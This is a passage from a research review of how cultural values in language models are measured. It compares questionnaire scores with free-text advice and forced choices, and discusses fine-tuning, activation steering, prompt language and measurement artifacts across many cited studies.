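- comment on the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable" and take a clear stance;
- comment on the same proposition, with the instruction "Feel free to express yourself".

GPT-4o converted the free answers back into survey options. On a sample of 200, the first two researchers accepted 95.7 percent of its conversions. Kabir and colleagues then scored how close each answer was to the country's survey answer:

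fit = 1 − |model's answer − human answer| / (number of options − 1)

If the human answer is 4 on a ten-point scale and the model's is 6, the fit is 1 − 2/9, or 78 percent. For questions without an ordered scale, a model's answer gets partial credit for matching elements. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and cover all five models on the World Values Survey items, with English prompts.

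| Country | Original scale | Reversed scale | Free text, clear stance | Free text, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Bangladesh | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| United States | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| All three | 67% | 66% | 69% | 70% |

Overall, unconstrained text fits only about three points better than the original scale, and most of that gain comes from the United States. For Germany, free text with a clear stance has the worst fit of all.

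Reversing the scale barely changes the averages but changes individual results a lot. GPT-4's fit to the United States fell from 74 to 49 percent, while Mistral's fit to Bangladesh rose from 57 to 76 percent. Across the 15 combinations of model and country, reversing the scale moved the fit up or down by an average of 8 points, and switching to unconstrained text moved it by an average of 10. Much of the apparent effect of free text could therefore be instability that any change to the prompt produces.

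Kabir and colleagues also count how often each of their four methods fits best. Two of the four use free text, so a free-text method should fit best half the time by chance. With English prompts, a free-text method fit best in 10 of the 15 comparisons, against an expected 7.5. The Bengali results are unusable because the published figures for all five models repeat the English ones, shifted by one column.

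The researchers emphasise that, on Hofstede's questions, only free text produced statistically significant correlations with the human scores. But with English prompts, only three of 60 results were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5 percent level.

The two formats also don't measure quite the same thing. Someone who considers abortion justifiable in most cases could choose 8 on the scale and still reject the proposition that it is always justifiable. The difference is larger for the Hofstede propositions, where a question about the respondent's own preferences becomes a statement about "the Germans".

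Free text showed when the models took no clear position, which the scales could not. When the models played Germans or Americans, about 5 to 7 percent of their free answers, mostly on God and abortion, took no position that GPT-4o could convert to a survey score. When they played Bangladeshis, every answer took a position it could convert. Kabir and colleagues think the answers without a position accurately reflect societies that treat such matters as private. But the difference may also mean that the models assume a Bangladeshi man's opinion about God is predictable, which would be a stereotype.

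### Choices as a middle form

Several studies have the model make a decision instead of writing a free reply. Making a decision is closer to giving advice than rating one's own values is, and a decision is easier to score than an essay.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested language models with both questionnaires and a hiring task. For the hiring task, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Five models then rated the letters. The same models also answered 180 survey questions. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model replied with a number or the full text, and these changes often moved the survey answers by more than the standard deviation between countries.

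The hiring preferences were no more dependable. A model's preference between individualist and collectivist letters changed significantly depending on whether the prompt described it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preferences on three of the six dimensions, although not significantly on individualism. This matters for advice because free-text replies normally include reasons, while questionnaire answers often don't. Khan and colleagues tested the stability of each measure but did not compare a model's survey score with its hiring preferences. Their results suggest that the correlation would be low even if both measured the same thing, because both are noisy.

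Survey questions that force a choice can create an apparent preference. When GPT-4o compared the value of saving lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it appeared to value some countries' people more than others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. Free-text replies also allow a model to express no preference.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared stated values with chosen actions, item by item. Seven models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as "social power" and "choosing own goals", in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic such as work or family. In a separate task they chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The main measure was the F1 score, here

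F1 = 2 × both reject / (2 × both reject + mismatches)

where "both reject" is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both tasks. The overall scores ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, and Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial.

Only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 pairs disagreed. F1 is much lower than the plain agreement rate because it ignores the many cases in which a model endorsed the value both times. But plain agreement overstates the consistency of a model that endorses nearly everything, because many of its answers would match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the overall F1 scores come from the pooled counts, kappa is about 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4o mini's stated values predict its choices moderately well and GPT-3.5's hardly at all.

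Some of the mismatches may arise because the actions don't clearly express the values. In one Indian workplace setting, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which most people would call ordinary management. For GPT-4o mini, the gap on "choosing own goals" was the largest of all 56 values in the Philippines but small in the United States, so a model's stated belief in independence may not predict the family advice it gives. Both tasks name a country and offer fixed options, so they don't measure defaults or free text.

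In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten items of the Inglehart–Welzel map into dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a decision about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of two options instead of reading a reply.

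Three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google were all on the secular and self-expression side of the map when given ordinary survey questions, and they moved further in that direction when given dilemmas. The two sets of results therefore agree in direction, but the larger distance with dilemmas may come from the scoring, which converts a 95 percent probability of choosing the tolerant option into 9.55 on the ten-point question about homosexuality. That score reflects how reliably the model prefers the tolerant option, and a model with only mildly tolerant views could still choose it 95 percent of the time.

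Dang and colleagues also gave both formats to 65 people in Vietnam, a rare human baseline. Direct answers and choices correlated at 0.65 for the importance of God, 0.58 for authority, 0.57 for homosexuality and 0.41 for children's independence. For the other six items, the correlations were between −0.30 and 0.20. Each person saw only three dilemmas per item, so noise lowers these figures. Still, a model whose survey answer on trust or national pride doesn't predict its choices may be no less consistent than people.

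### The evidence by kind of agreement

The table includes the studies of choices, which have no free text, because they test the same link between stated values and behaviour.

| Study | Models | Survey result | Free-text or choice result | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B | Agreed with 19 and 23 propositions that they rejected in free text | Rejected the same propositions | Same answer: no, on about a third |
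| Wright and colleagues | Six open-weight models | Stances differ widely between political personas | Many justifications shared between personas | Same answer: depends on the persona |
| Wang and colleagues | Three OpenAI models | Closest to English speakers | Lists lean towards English-speaking countries | Direction: yes. Ranking: depends on the distance used |
| Karinshak and colleagues | Four US models | Below neutral on all nine dimensions | Above neutral on eight | Direction: no on eight of nine, possibly because of the scale |
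| Karinshak and colleagues | Four Chinese models | Above neutral on all nine dimensions | Above neutral on seven | Direction: yes on seven of nine. Ranking of all eight models: none on average |
| Kabir and colleagues | Five models playing a role | Average fit to the country 67% | Average fit 70% | Compares fit to people, not the two answers |
| Lee and colleagues (DOVE) | 12 models | Scores from five existing tests | Value codes in essays | Ranking: average correlation 0.06 |
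| Khan and colleagues | Five models | Changes with the format | Hiring ratings also change with the format | Not tested |
| Shen and colleagues | Seven models | Agreement with 56 values | Choice between two actions | Same answer: 81–86%, much less after correcting for chance |
| Dang and colleagues | Three small models | Secular and self-expression | Same side, further out | Direction: yes |

The evidence that free text and surveys agree is strongest for the direction of a model's cultural lean. In separate studies, Eren and colleagues found a lean towards self-expression in questionnaire answers, and Zhang and colleagues found one in replies to everyday requests. The evidence that both methods rank models in the same order is poor, so a survey score is a weak basis for choosing the less individualist of two models. Answers to particular questions often match, but not reliably enough to predict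 a model's reply to the applicant from its survey answer about obedience.

### Does a closer match to people make free text the better measure?

Karinshak and colleagues and Kabir and colleagues both prefer free text, partly because its results are closer to a country's human scores. This reasoning assumes that the model should match the country, but the measurement is supposed to test whether it does. If a model gives individualist advice to everyone, an accurate method should place it far from Bangladesh. A method can also produce a close match by giving every model moderate scores, because most countries have moderate scores too.

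The results don't consistently favour free text even if the assumption holds. In LLM-GLOBE, the average distance from the human scores is smaller for written answers than for ratings among the US models (0.84 points against 1.68), but slightly larger among the Chinese ones (0.87 against 0.82). On gender egalitarianism, the Chinese models' written answers are 2.6 points from Chinese managers' scores, while the models' ratings are 0.5 points away. The US models' gain would also disappear if their ratings were reversed, as in the check above, because the distance for ratings would then be 0.63.

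"Break the Checkbox" tells the model to be a man from Berlin, so matching Germany is a reasonable goal. A better match there means better role-play, but it gives no reason to expect that free text also measures defaults better, since a user who mentions no country hasn't asked the model to match one.

Karinshak and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on human scores. The written answers gave similar results for different models, as one might expect of models with overlapping training data, while the ratings varied widely. This is a fair reason to distrust the ratings but weaker evidence for the written answers. The same jury scored all of those answers, and a jury that rarely gave extreme scores would also make the models look alike.

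A better way to choose between the formats would be to test which one predicts a model's behaviour in a third setting, such as its replies to real users who name no country. Lee and colleagues tested DOVE on offensive-comment benchmarks, which are too different from family advice to show which format to choose.

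## Where do the defaults come from, and why might surveys and free text diverge?

Cultural defaults may come from a model's training, from a failure to use what the model knows, or from the language of the prompt. Questionnaires and free text may give different results because choosing a number is a different task from giving advice. Experiments support part of each explanation. When researchers changed the training stage, the prompt or a model's internal activity, the output changed. There is weaker evidence that models choose more varied examples in languages with more online text, which is based only on a correlation, and that they give questionnaires the answers that look best, which is based only on an indirect pattern.

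### What fine-tuning changes

The most direct evidence on training comes from CROQ, a set of questions that tell a model to choose a place. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the 1,320 English questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models. The table shows the results for both versions.

| Model | Countries named | Normalised entropy | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Mentions of China |
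|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 116 → 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
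| Qwen2.5 7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 35 → 140 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 |

Six of the eight models named more countries after tuning, but the references became less evenly spread in seven. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that entropy fell in every model, although their figures show a slight rise for Gemma 2 9B.

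Part of the fall comes from the formula, which divides by the logarithm of the number of countries. If that number is the count of countries each model named, as the paper's description suggests, we can undo the division and express the spread as the number of countries in an equivalent even split. For Llama 3.1 70B, this number fell from about 43 before tuning to 29 after it, so the model did become more concentrated. For Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 29 to 40, and by this measure both Gemma models became more varied.

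After tuning, mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in only four. The United States was already the most mentioned country in six of the eight base models, so its prominence in English seems to come from pretraining, while Japan's comes mostly from the later stages. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also found that mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, which are Chinese, and fell in the other five. This is evidence against their argument that tuning makes models alike whatever their origin.

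To find out which training stage matters, they tested OLMo models, whose intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI publishes. OLMo-2-7B's normalised entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed in the remaining training. Its mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 at the same stage. In Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and hardly changed those of the United States. Because the same stage favoured a different country in each model, the content of the fine-tuning data probably matters, though they didn't alter that data to check.

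The base models also received a different prompt. It began with four sample questions and answers, two of which named a country, and the researchers discarded any reply that repeated a country from the samples. Llama 3.1 70B's base version gave no usable answer 783 times, compared with 13 for the tuned version. Some of the discarded replies may have been genuine choices, and excluding them could make a base model's choices look more evenly spread across countries than they are. As a check, the researchers gave the base models' prompt to three tuned OLMo models, and the United States and Japan generally stayed prominent. All the tests were in English, and they measured which countries the models choose by default, not which norms they default to.

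The evidence on the amount of training text is weaker. Models named more places in languages with more text on the web, but the linear correlation is only 0.50, compared with 0.84 for ranks, and it is not significant for two of the eight models. English, French and Spanish also have speakers on several continents, so the correlation can't separate the amount of text from the variety of people who wrote it.

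### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is the usual colour there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of gap in seven models, using questions about likely names, cities and cultural facts. Each question had two options, one of them American. For Turkish, for example, the gap is

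share of Turkish answers to English questions that begin "I live in Turkey" − share of Turkish answers to the same questions in Turkish, with no country stated

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap, so full sentences about the user weren't necessary.

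Veselovsky and colleagues then looked inside Gemma 2 9B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. They copied activations from a prompt with a cultural cue into a prompt without one, one layer at a time. Doing this in the middle layers, roughly 23 to 30, made the local answer much more likely. Both a stated country and the language alone worked as cues, though language had a weaker effect.

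The next experiment, called steering, added the cue directly to the activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that stated a country, subtracted the average for the same prompts without it, and called the difference v. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the activations at one layer:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B then gave the answer that matched the culture.

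| Culture | No country stated | Steered with its own v | Steered with the average v of the other cultures | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 68% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 69% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 68% | 91% |
| United States | 60% | 74% | 66% | 90% |

For the four cultures other than the United States, steering closed 25 to 63 percent of the gap between prompts that state no country and prompts that state one. A v calculated only from questions about names also improved the answers about cities. The average v from other cultures seems to work partly as a general signal to match the culture of the prompt's language. It raised the share of American answers to English questions, which it would not have done if it only pushed the model away from the American option.

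The researchers changed the model's activations and its answers changed as a result, which is experimental evidence that the model holds cultural knowledge it doesn't normally use. It is less clear that the model defaults to American answers when it doesn't use this knowledge. When English questions named no country, Gemma gave the American answer only 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50 percent. Many of Gemma's apparent defaults may therefore not reflect a cultural preference. GPT-4o declined to choose an answer for 64 percent of the questions about cities when they gave no cultural context.

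Five models wrote 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. Every model's stories were more alike when the prompt stated the country where the user lived, and an LLM judge rated them more stereotypical. Steering Gemma produced more varied stories than stating the country did, and the judge rated them less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. No readers from the cultures concerned checked these findings.

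Unused knowledge would also explain why the models in *TALES* could often answer questions about their own mistakes, and it is one reason surveys and free text might disagree. A questionnaire that assigns the model a Turkish identity tests what it knows when cued, while a request for advice that mentions no culture tests what it uses without a cue. But names and cities are very different from norms about family duty, and steering experiments have not shown that a model's default norms change in the same way.

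### Does the language of the prompt supply the culture?

If training text in each language reflected its speakers' values, a prompt in Hindi should bring out Indian values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) tested this with ten models and 63 survey items, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey. The study used 11 languages, each paired with one country or region, and native speakers corrected the translations. The prompts asked for the perspective of "a human" or of a person of a named nationality.

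For each question or dimension, they correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with residents' answers. The table's last column shows how much the World Values Survey answers varied between countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For people, this figure was 0.21.

| Prompt | Correlation, Hofstede's dimensions | Correlation, World Values Survey | Variation between countries |
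|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes had little to do with how the countries differ. Naming a culture therefore had a larger effect than changing the language only on how closely the answers matched people's. In the advice audit, changing the language alone made a large difference only in Hindi.

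Which of the two best prompts ranks first depends on the calculation. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared whole profiles of answers country by country, the average correlation was 0.47 for language alone, 0.57 for the local language with a nationality and 0.55 for English with a nationality. So using both cues is not reliably better than naming the nationality in English.

Neither cue reliably removed the underlying lean. With almost every prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. The exception was a request for an Arab perspective, which brought them closest to the answers of people in Iran and Turkey. When the models were asked in English to reply as an Indian person, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of Indian respondents and 0.72 with those of American respondents. Japan's place in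 this group is easier to explain than its popularity in CROQ, because Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of Germans.

A cue can also make two countries look more different than they are. When prompts targeted a country by language, nationality or both, the models listed independence among the most important qualities for children 25 percent of the time for India and 95 percent for the Netherlands. Among survey respondents, the figures were 58 percent in India and 53 percent in the Netherlands.

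The study is an experiment because it varies the prompt, but changing the prompt's language can also change a question's meaning. The official German version of the question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. Some of the effect of language may therefore come from these differences in meaning. All the items were also forced-choice, so the study can't show whether advice written in Hindi expresses Indian norms.

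### How the questionnaire itself changes the answer

Survey questions are about the respondent's own life, and a chatbot has no agreed way to answer them. When GPT-4 wasn't told to reply as a human, it sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found similar switches in other models and left prompts without that instruction out of their analysis of values. The problem largely disappears in advice, which is about the user's life. A survey with no stated perspective may therefore average two unrelated kinds of answer, which would be enough to make its results differ from those for free text.

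Surveys and chats also differ in how the model produces its answer. Researchers running a survey often ask for a number right away and record the model's most probable reply, while a chatbot usually gives reasons and picks its words partly at random. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) varied both features with 143 World Values Survey questions and four small models. The table shows the mean squared difference between each model's answers and the American averages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

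| Model | Number only, most probable reply | Number only, sampled | Reasons first, most probable reply | Reasons first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Among people, the same measure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Depending on the settings, Mistral 7B is either fairly close to Americans or much farther from them than Germans are from Iranians. The model's lowest and highest values correspond to typical errors of about 1.3 and 3.9 points on a ten-point question.

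Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages. Some of that gain arises because averaging varied answers moves a model's score towards the middle of the scale, where most national averages lie. Giving reasons had no consistent effect. Combined with sampling, it helped three models and made EuroLLM worse, although Libovický recommends the combination in general.

How close a model appears to a country also depends on the measure. People's answers to different questions are related. For example, those who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers goes together, across people and across repeated runs of a model, and then measured the distance between these patterns. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and 1.17 to 2.13 between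 the models and Americans. Mistral 7B, which had the closest average answers, was at 1.62. Some of this may be noise, since surveys have thousands of respondents and a model has far fewer runs. But if a model's answers are related to each other differently from people's, its position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is a poor guide to its advice about a job abroad, even when every answer is close to the American average.

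These experiments show that format changes survey scores, but not how much of the disagreement between surveys and free text is due to format, because the models in Libovický's study still ended by giving a number.

Models may also recognise a values questionnaire and give the answers that look best, as people sometimes do with an interviewer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's results fit this idea. The models rated family "very important" in 98 percent of replies. They chose tolerance as a quality to encourage in children 92 percent of the time, while 64 percent of people did. They almost always put the environment before the economy, although more than half of respondents in Egypt, Japan, the United States and Russia chose the economy.

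The same pattern would appear if training had given the models those preferences, in which case their advice should show them too. Dang and colleagues help to separate the two explanations by turning survey items into dilemmas about companies and families. If models gave socially desirable answers because the survey was recognisable, the lean should shrink in the dilemmas. It grew instead in the three models they tested, though the scoring may have caused that. Social desirability could plausibly explain some survey answers, but these results don't establish that it explains why surveys and free text diverge.

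### Does training on survey values change free text?

The strongest test of whether survey values and free text are connected is to train a model on one and measure the other. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a training set from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study. They kept the 41 of 59 question groups that concern what people ought to do, and sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 examples.

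They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe using direct preference optimisation, which makes the fitting reply more probable relative to the other one. They tested the copies on the 900 open-ended dilemmas from LLM-GLOBE, which are based on a different survey. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated the average distance between these scores and those of each country's managers.

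Training reduced that distance by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison for India, the researchers replaced the survey respondents with invented personas and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The distance fell by 7.0 percent with the personas and 18.1 percent with the survey data. Using real answers therefore reduced the distance further, although training on any varied set of dilemmas seems to help a little.

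Evaluators also compared replies from the original model and the trained model, one from each. They chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country's values with a probability of 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. The probability in Brazil, 0.58, was not significantly above chance. The prompts were drawn from those with the largest difference in automated scores, so the preference would probably be weaker for an ordinary request.

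The copies for different countries were still very similar, and kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Copies trained with supervised fine-tuning instead kept 30 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change that all the copies share, such as less extreme replies, rather than from learning specifically Indian or Japanese values. Scores on gender egalitarianism barely changed. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training made these scores harder to change, which is plausible but untested.

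*PLURAL* is good experimental evidence that training can change the norms in a model's advice. It is weaker evidence that survey answers and free text share a common source, because the survey answers were converted into written dilemmas before training. The model was both trained and tested on giving advice, so the result doesn't show whether its own questionnaire answers would change by the same amount.

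Training on survey data in a plainer form seems to work less well. Libovický, Adilazuarda and colleagues found in *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) that training on World Values Survey data can make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and damage its factual knowledge. The *PLURAL* models did not lose general ability on a standard knowledge test. Turning the survey answers into realistic situations may have protected them, but comparing two separate projects can't show which difference between them mattered.

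## What could make these measurements misleading?

Measuring a model's cultural default assumes that the model has one, that a scale designed for people also works for models, that the human data are a suitable reference, and that a difference from those data is a fault. Even a study with careful prompts and a large sample could produce misleading results if any of these assumptions is false.

### Is there a stable value to measure?

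Someone who would never contradict their father at a family dinner may argue freely with him about the family shop's accounts. *Repertoires, Not Scores* draws on contemporary sociology to argue that cultural competence consists of this kind of adjustment. People use different parts of a repertoire of cultural resources in different situations, instead of expressing one fixed set of values everywhere. If that is right, a model whose advice changes with the situation may be behaving competently, but a benchmark that compares its average position with a national mean would penalize the model for this.

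Human data give the argument some support. In Yao and colleagues' study of four Asian countries, people's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. People gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but gave self-direction three times the weight of conformity on their own life choices (0.36 against 0.12). A language model translated the values people listed into the questionnaire's categories, which adds error, so the true link between questionnaire answers and rankings may be somewhat stronger.

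But variation can also be meaningless. Khan and colleagues point out that most evaluations assume a model's cultural alignment stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Their tests contradict this. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions produced a different answer from the original wording. The rewordings changed the tone and the description of the respondent, but not the situation, so cultural skill is unlikely to explain the different answers.

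*Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes a measure called persistence to separate the two kinds of variation:

persistence = shift between different situations / shift between wordings of the same situation

Suppose a model favours going abroad in 80 percent of its private replies to the applicant with the job offer, but in only 50 percent of the columns it writes about the same problem for a family magazine, a shift of 30 percentage points. If rewording either request typically moves the share by 10 points, persistence is 30/10 = 3. If rewording typically moves it by 30 points, persistence is 1, and the apparent adaptation is no larger than the effect of rewording.

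High persistence doesn't show that the model adapts in the right way. The paper proposes checking this with repertoire alignment, which compares the model's answers with people's answers to the same question in the same situation. If Indian writers favoured going in 50 percent of private replies and 80 percent of columns, the model would have shifted by the right amount in the wrong direction. Its persistence would still be 3, but its answers would differ from theirs by 30 points in both situations.

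*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test of persistence. Five models repeatedly chose between pairs from a list of 15 countries, for example which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The question came either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the country preferences in 22 of 60 tests (37 percent). Rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10 percent), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5 percent), about what chance would produce. These results suggest that the task matters more than the wording, but dividing 37 by 10 would not give the model's persistence, because the percentages are based on the number of significant results and not the size of the shifts. Three positive tests are also too few for a precise comparison.

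The shifts were also similar across models. Compared with its own average, every model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when it got the question alone. Asking the question alone is therefore one situation among others, and a default measured that way may favour rich countries more than the same model's ordinary writing does. The pattern suggests that the variation is not purely random, but it can't show competence because no human writers did the same tasks.

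When the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or a nuclear war, they ranked them in nearly the same overall order in every task (an average rank correlation of 0.96). The order within a subject, such as lives saved in different regions, was less stable. These experiments don't show whether a default about family duty would be as stable as the overall order or vary more, like the order within a subject.

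### Does a human scale mean the same for a model?

Two people with the same attitude should get the same score on a scale, whichever country they live in. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In the usual model, an answer to a survey question has three parts:

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + noise

Comparing two groups' averages is safe only if each question has the same starting point in both groups and its answers reflect the attitude being measured equally strongly. In a country where people can lose their jobs for signing a petition, even those who care deeply about politics may say they would never sign one. This lowers the question's starting point, so the country looks less interested in participation than it is. A language model can't sign a petition or lose a job, so its answer may depend on entirely different things.

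Even human surveys fail strict versions of this test. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sokolov analysed an index of emancipative values devised by Welzel, one of the map's creators, and found that only the part about personal choices is invariant across countries. Welzel and others reply that the requirement is too strict, and Meuleman and colleagues answer that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. The problem seems to be much worse for language models.

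The best evidence comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models 29 human measures of personality and attitudes to risk. Many such measures mix statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Anxious people agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent who agrees with everything shows a bias towards one end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, the two can be separated:

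trait = 3 + ½ × (average on "worry" items − average on "cool" items)

bias = ½ × (average on "worry" items + average on "cool" items) − 3

A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the test had used only the "worry" items, the model would have looked anxious. For personality, this bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. The bias was weaker in the most capable models but still present.

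Meyer and colleagues did not test cultural values. If their result carries over to them, it would help explain why survey scores and free text rank models so differently. It would also support the suspicion that each model in LLM-GLOBE favoured one part of the scale. It casts less doubt on a lean that all models share, because the figures concern differences between models.

Models may also differ from one another along different dimensions than people do. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47 percent of the variation between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test of a personality questionnaire in which the items did not group as they do for people, even where the result of the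 usual internal consistency check was good. Positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map may be hard to interpret for the same reason, as Libovický's results suggested.

### Is the Western lean a product of the questionnaire?

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the finding that models fall on the self-expression side of that map, then asked how precisely the ten questions can place any one model. For each model and question they computed

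noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

If scores vary by 0.5 points across repeated runs, 0.7 across wordings and 1.0 across models, the noise from runs and wordings is 1.2 times the typical difference between models. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o mini was mostly stable. The question on abortion was the least reliable. The two questions closest to family advice, on children's qualities and respect for authority, were the most reliable.

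Refusals can also distort the results, because models may be most likely to refuse the questions that best separate cultures. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused the one on national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean comes less from training data than from the way researchers have given the survey to models. They argue mainly that models built for other populations don't shift towards those populations. Three Chinese Qwen models were on the self-expression side, and AceGPT couldn't be placed because one of its answers was missing. When they replaced that answer with the middle of the scale, purely as an illustration, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries.

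This evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A model with no position on the map can't show where Arabic training leads, the Qwen models may have learned from a great deal of English text, and every prompt was in English. The ratio also uses the spread between models as its signal, so a question that all models answered in nearly the same Western way could get a poor ratio even though their shared lean was easy to see. Noise in individual answers would scatter models across the map, so it doesn't explain why all ten models with a position were on the same side.

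The lean also appears without a questionnaire. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested how often three models' answers fitted documented local norms, and compared five English-speaking countries with 70 others. With no context, the English-speaking countries' advantage in free text was 22 points for Llama, 26 for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. In multiple choice it was 8, −1 and 11 points. If the survey format created the lean, the advantage should have been smaller in free text, but it was larger for all three models. Nguyen and Ahmad's results are a better reason to doubt a model's exact coordinates than to doubt the lean.

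### GYROval's attempt at a steadier test

Didenko and colleagues replaced the survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The scenarios combine seven themes, eight aspects of the map's two axes and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf and judging someone else's actions. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times. The researchers then checked whether the models kept the same order when the role, theme, language or temperature changed.

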